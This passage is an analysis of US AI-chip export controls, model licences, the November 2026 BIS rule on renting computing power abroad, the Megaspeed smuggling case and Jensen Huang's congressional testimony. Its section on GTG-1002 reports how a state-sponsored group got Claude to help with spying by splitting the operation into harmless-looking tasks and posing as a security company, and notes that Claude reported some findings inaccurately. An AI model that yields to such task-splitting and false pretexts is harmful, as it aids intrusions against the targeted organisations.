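Supporters of the controls argue that even a short lead gives defenders valuable time. If American companies have the best model first, they can use it to search their own software for flaws and write patches, which their customers install. By the time a rival has an equally good model, many of the flaws it could find are gone.

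In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. That is about the same as their lag on general tests. Whether the lag gives defenders enough time depends on how quickly people install patches.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of machines still open to attack halves every two months. It falls to 25 percent after four months and 9 percent after seven. Owners of factory equipment or hospital devices often take much longer to patch them, because they can't easily switch the machines off. If the share of those machines still open to attack halves every six months, it is 63 percent after four months and 45 percent after seven. A lead of four to seven months would help a lot in protecting web browsers and phones, which mostly update themselves,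 but much less in protecting a waterworks.

These figures start from the day a patch is available, but defenders first have to get the model, find the flaw and write the patch, which uses up part of the lead. A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker fixed, then look for customers who haven't installed the patch. An intruder may need only one open machine, and if nine percent of 100,000 machines are still open, that leaves 9,000.

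The institute's estimate may also overstate the time available. It covers open-weight models, but a Chinese cyber unit might have access to better models that their developers have not published, or might use an American model.

The benefit of chip controls is limited to the part of the lead that they cause. The rough calculation for Chinese models in general put that part at between two weeks and nine months. If the controls account for three months of the lead on cyber tasks, and the number of open machines halves every two months, then about a third as many machines are open when a Chinese model arrives as there would have been without the controls. If they account for two weeks, about 16 percent fewer are open. It is therefore plausible that even a short delay helps, provided that defenders use the time, but no public evidence shows how many attacks such a delay has prevented.

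### A spying campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used its Claude model for spying. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

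Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions in each operation. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by splitting the operation into tasks that looked harmless and by pretending to work for a security company. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

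Almost all of this comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for others to check its claims. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since it sells AI for defence against such attacks, although it had to admit that its own safeguards had failed.

Restrictions on chip exports could not have prevented this campaign, because the attackers did not need their own AI chips. Claude ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented, so the group needed only accounts, although Anthropic did not offer the service in China.

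Strict chip controls also wouldn't have done much if the group had run a model itself. One copy of Kimi K3 runs on about 20 H100s and can work on many tasks at once, so an operation against 30 targets might need a few dozen chips. China's military can get that many, and one of its cyber units was already asking for A100-class servers in early 2024.

Using Claude left the group exposed to Anthropic, which could see what it was doing, close its accounts and warn the targets. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no supplier watching it. Its operations are limited by the quality of the available models, which chip controls might affect, rather than by an American company's rules.

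### Licences for models

In 2026 the US government required a licence for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access to finished models, whereas chip controls cover the hardware a rival would need to build or run its own.

Access to a model that stays on its developer's computers is in some ways easier to control than a chip. The developer can check customers before giving them accounts, watch for misuse and cut off access at any moment, while Nvidia can do little about a chip it has already sold. But the developer has to know who the customer is, and GTG-1002 had passed itself off as an ordinary security business.

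Such a licence can also weaken defence. American networks depend on software written in other countries, and the argument about patching holds only if the people who maintain that software get the best models early, so a licence that delays a maintainer in Berlin or Bangalore shortens the lead it is meant to protect.

The licence requirement does not cover Chinese models. If open-weight models match American ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months, refusing a rival access to an American model is useful for about that long. After that, the rival can download a similar model, and nobody can withdraw it. Chip controls might slow a rival in developing its own capability, but neither they nor model licences do much to stop it from using models that are already public.

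The more general US control on model weights ended in November 2026, as Holland & Knight note, when BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Renting had become attractive because the 2023 rule left its status unclear. BIS had restricted chips sent to another country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but had not expressly said whether this included chips whose computing power a Chinese company rented. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top importers of AI chips. By late 2026, rented chips may have provided about a third of the computing power China could use to train its most advanced models.

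The new rule appeared on 16 November and took effect three days later. A seller now needs a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places.

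An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,800 = about 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounder figure for the limit, 750 H100s or H200s. The limit for Nvidia's more powerful B200 is about 330 chips.

A company with 750 H100s could still repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in about five months. Larger models would take much longer, and training would leave no chips for experiments. But 750 H100s could hold up to 37 copies of Kimi K3, more than enough for a spying campaign like that of GTG-1002. The limit is therefore much better suited to slowing the development of new models than to preventing cyber units from using existing ones.

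BIS also anticipated that a cloud company might divide its chips among several buildings. The limit applies to "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that operate as a single pool of computing power. A Chinese company could perhaps stay below the limit at several unconnected sites and use them to serve customers or run small experiments, but it would have to link them to combine them for one large training run.

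The restriction also covers indirect access. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that it applies when a customer from a neutral country rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. A manufacturer also cannot avoid it by building American chips into a foreign product. For many other goods, US rules ignore a small American share of a foreign product's value, but they make no such allowance for these chips.

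### New licences for five countries

The second part of the rule deals with chips that may be diverted after delivery. BIS now requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Officials review applications case by case and consider how well the country enforces its own export controls. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need the licence, but the exporter has to send BIS monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates also has a new licence requirement, with an exception for deals involving only certain approved companies.

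BIS threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on what they can sell to the United States. The choice of Malaysia and Singapore fits the public evidence on smuggling, much of which concerns chips sent through Southeast Asia. But smugglers can move to other countries faster than BIS can update its list, which is presumably why BIS kept the power to add countries.

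The third part concerns companies that design chips and have them made elsewhere. Chip factories must treat an advanced processor as a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS reduced the number of ways they can do so. This is meant to prevent more cases like Huawei's, whose designs TSMC produced in large numbers. It also affects friendly countries. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

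### The exemption for recommendations

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" matters to companies such as ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos.

It covers only systems that developers designed exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting things to users, and that they use for nothing else. A system does not qualify if it generates new text, pictures or software, or contains a model designed to do so.

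It will be as hard to enforce as the conditions on H200 sales, since an inspector can't see what a chip is computing. Anyone who uses the exemption must at least report the Chinese company's name, the amount of computing power and the checks performed, which gives BIS something to investigate. Without the exemption, BIS would have restricted a large civilian business that had little connection to the dangers the agency named.

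### Who has to check

Companies do most of the work. A chip seller usually cannot see who logs in to a data centre, so the rule requires the seller to ask the operator.

| Company | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Seller of chips or servers | Obtain the data centre's customer checks, including whether companies or people from China or other listed countries own or control a customer; tell the buyer that a later change of use may need a licence |
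| Data-centre owner or operator | Know its customers; get a licence before it provides more than 12 million TPP to the restricted companies |
| Data centre already above the limit | Get a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing future supplies |
| Exporter serving an American company in one of the five countries | Report the parties and destinations to BIS every month |
| Chip factory or packaging company | Establish who designed an advanced chip and whether BIS accepts that designer |

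If an operator won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use, so sellers can no longer protect themselves by not asking. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the refusal as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before going ahead.

But the checks depend on honest answers. A Chinese developer could rent through a front company with a foreign director, and a seller in California would have few ways to find out. The firms that bid for the PLA's Nvidia servers hid their identities in similar ways.

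Ownership is also only an indirect way to identify a military customer. The rule applies equally to a Chinese online tutor and a missile laboratory, and a laboratory that wants only sixteen chips stays far below the limit.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, prompted the rule. Press reports trace much of the alleged smuggling to Megaspeed. The company denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the matter.

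A joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026) outlines the history of the Megaspeed case. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes (2026) reports that Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

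Nvidia's ban did not bind anybody else, and Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 17 months later. On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the company listed for months. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) quotes him as saying "Commerce has the pen". The same article cites McGuire, the former official, who said that Megaspeed had kept buying chips after Nvidia's ban and who asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries.

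In the joint statement, Commerce did not explain the delay. Keeping the investigation secret would be a weak reason, because agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025. The truce with China may have played a part. Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List since October 2025, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*, and the truce began at the end of that month, but the timing alone does not show that the truce caused the delay.

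Senator Maria Cantwell complained about the delay in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 15 November. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that she also cited press accounts of Alibaba and ByteDance training models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. BIS announced the new rule the next day. The Megaspeed affair probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents, since BIS could hardly have written a complicated rule in the week after the story became front-page news, and lawyers had long expected one.

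BIS, which now has to enforce the rule, added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to publish it. WilmerHale takes this unusual remark as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### An Entity List entry with a possible hole

A week later Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that officials will apply a presumption of denial to licence applications. Commerce cited the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users. Neither that reason nor the joint statement identified a military user, so even if the suspicions are right, the public case concerns how many chips reached China, not how the PLA used them.

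McGuire objected that the listing would have "zero effect" on Megaspeed's purchases of AI chips. According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), his reason was that BIS had not applied a special version of the foreign direct product rule to the company. Without that version, he said, chips made abroad could still reach Megaspeed unless other US rules covered them.

Other US rules do seem to cover the most important foreign-made chips. If the ordinary direct product rule for AI chips applies worldwide, as Morrison Foerster concluded, an H100 made in Taiwan is already subject to US rules, so the new listing would apply to it. Singapore and Malaysia also have their own new licence requirements. McGuire's objection is stronger for foreign-made chips that are too weak to fall under the AI-chip limits. It is also fair to ask why BIS left out a provision that would have removed the doubt.

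One of the seven companies was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said it had never diverted restricted chips. Earlier that year BIS, which listed the subsidiary, had approved the sale of 75,000 AI chips to the parent company in China.

### Doubts about the law and its enforcement

The legal basis of the rental rule is open to challenge, because the rule departs from BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power is not an export. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed new powers from Congress to do what it has now done without them. BIS could answer that it is regulating the use of American chips, not the rental service itself. A court might accept that argument more readily for a new shipment than for chips a foreign company has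 owned for years.

BIS also said that part of the restriction was not new, because the 2023 wording "for an entity" had always covered a data centre where a restricted company used more than half of the computing power. It advised companies that had broken this rule to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, written by lawyers, mocks this as a ban that companies had somehow been under since 2023 without seeing it. A company that followed BIS's published advice could now face penalties, and may be less inclined to trust such advice in future.

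Others thought the government had been too lenient. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a New York Times report that Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions on AI-chip sales to China. The report also describes a Malaysian data centre, due to open in 2027, that is expected to use hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to supply computing power to a large Chinese technology company. Its operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. These are allegations, and the client relationship doesn't by itself show any influence on the policy.

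The project will be a useful test of the rule. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, which is a guess, $200 million buys 4,000 chips, more than five times the limit. The operator would need a licence, and BIS would have to make that decision in public, or at least under congressional scrutiny.

Under the rule, officials will review applications for large rentals case by case, as they do for the H200 in China, rather than refuse them all.

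The government's record on enforcement is disputed. In their joint statement, the two departments said that 17 people had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump and that penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden years. They did not give the penalty amounts or announce any charges against Megaspeed. RedState also reports that Singapore had asked for American help tracing server shipments, and that two people familiar with the case described the cooperation as limited.

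### Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. The board brought him back as president and chief executive on 23 November, and he held those posts when he testified to Congress in early December.

His resignation followed reports about his private life, including a personal relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. Because of that relationship, Congress wanted to know whether Nvidia had checked Megaspeed as carefully as other customers. *Key takeaways from Huang's congressional testimony* (Ozimek, 2026) cites the House Foreign Affairs Committee as saying that the former chief executive had unmonitored access at least once to his phone and computer, which held confidential company information. Huang said he had no reason to believe that she had taken anything.

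On 1 December, Jensen Huang answered questions from leaders of two House committees in private for nearly 12 hours. According to the Foreign Affairs Committee, he could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them or why it had stopped selling to the company. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision to stop the sales, though Nvidia may have acted on a suspicion it never confirmed.

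In May 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. The committee said he now refused to answer when members asked whether he stood by such remarks. Two days later he told senators that he believed smuggling was happening. This reverses one of the better-known denials, but he gave no numbers that would improve estimates of how many chips China has obtained.

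Nvidia announced new safeguards on the eve of the House interview. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Nvidia will hire a chief compliance officer and require customers to use software that tracks its chips. Tracking could expose a diverted server, but it would be less useful against renting, because rented chips stay where the buyer said they would be.

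The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying of the route for advanced chips to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said that no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Both parties thus wanted stricter controls, while the administration was still licensing H200s for China.

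Huang defended overseas sales by saying that limits on American suppliers help Huawei and other foreign competitors. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, planned to hold public hearings after his party took control of the House in January. He wanted to hear from Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

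In early December 2026 the rental rule was in force but still provisional. Companies had until 18 January to comment on it, and data centres already above the limit had until 17 February to obtain licences.
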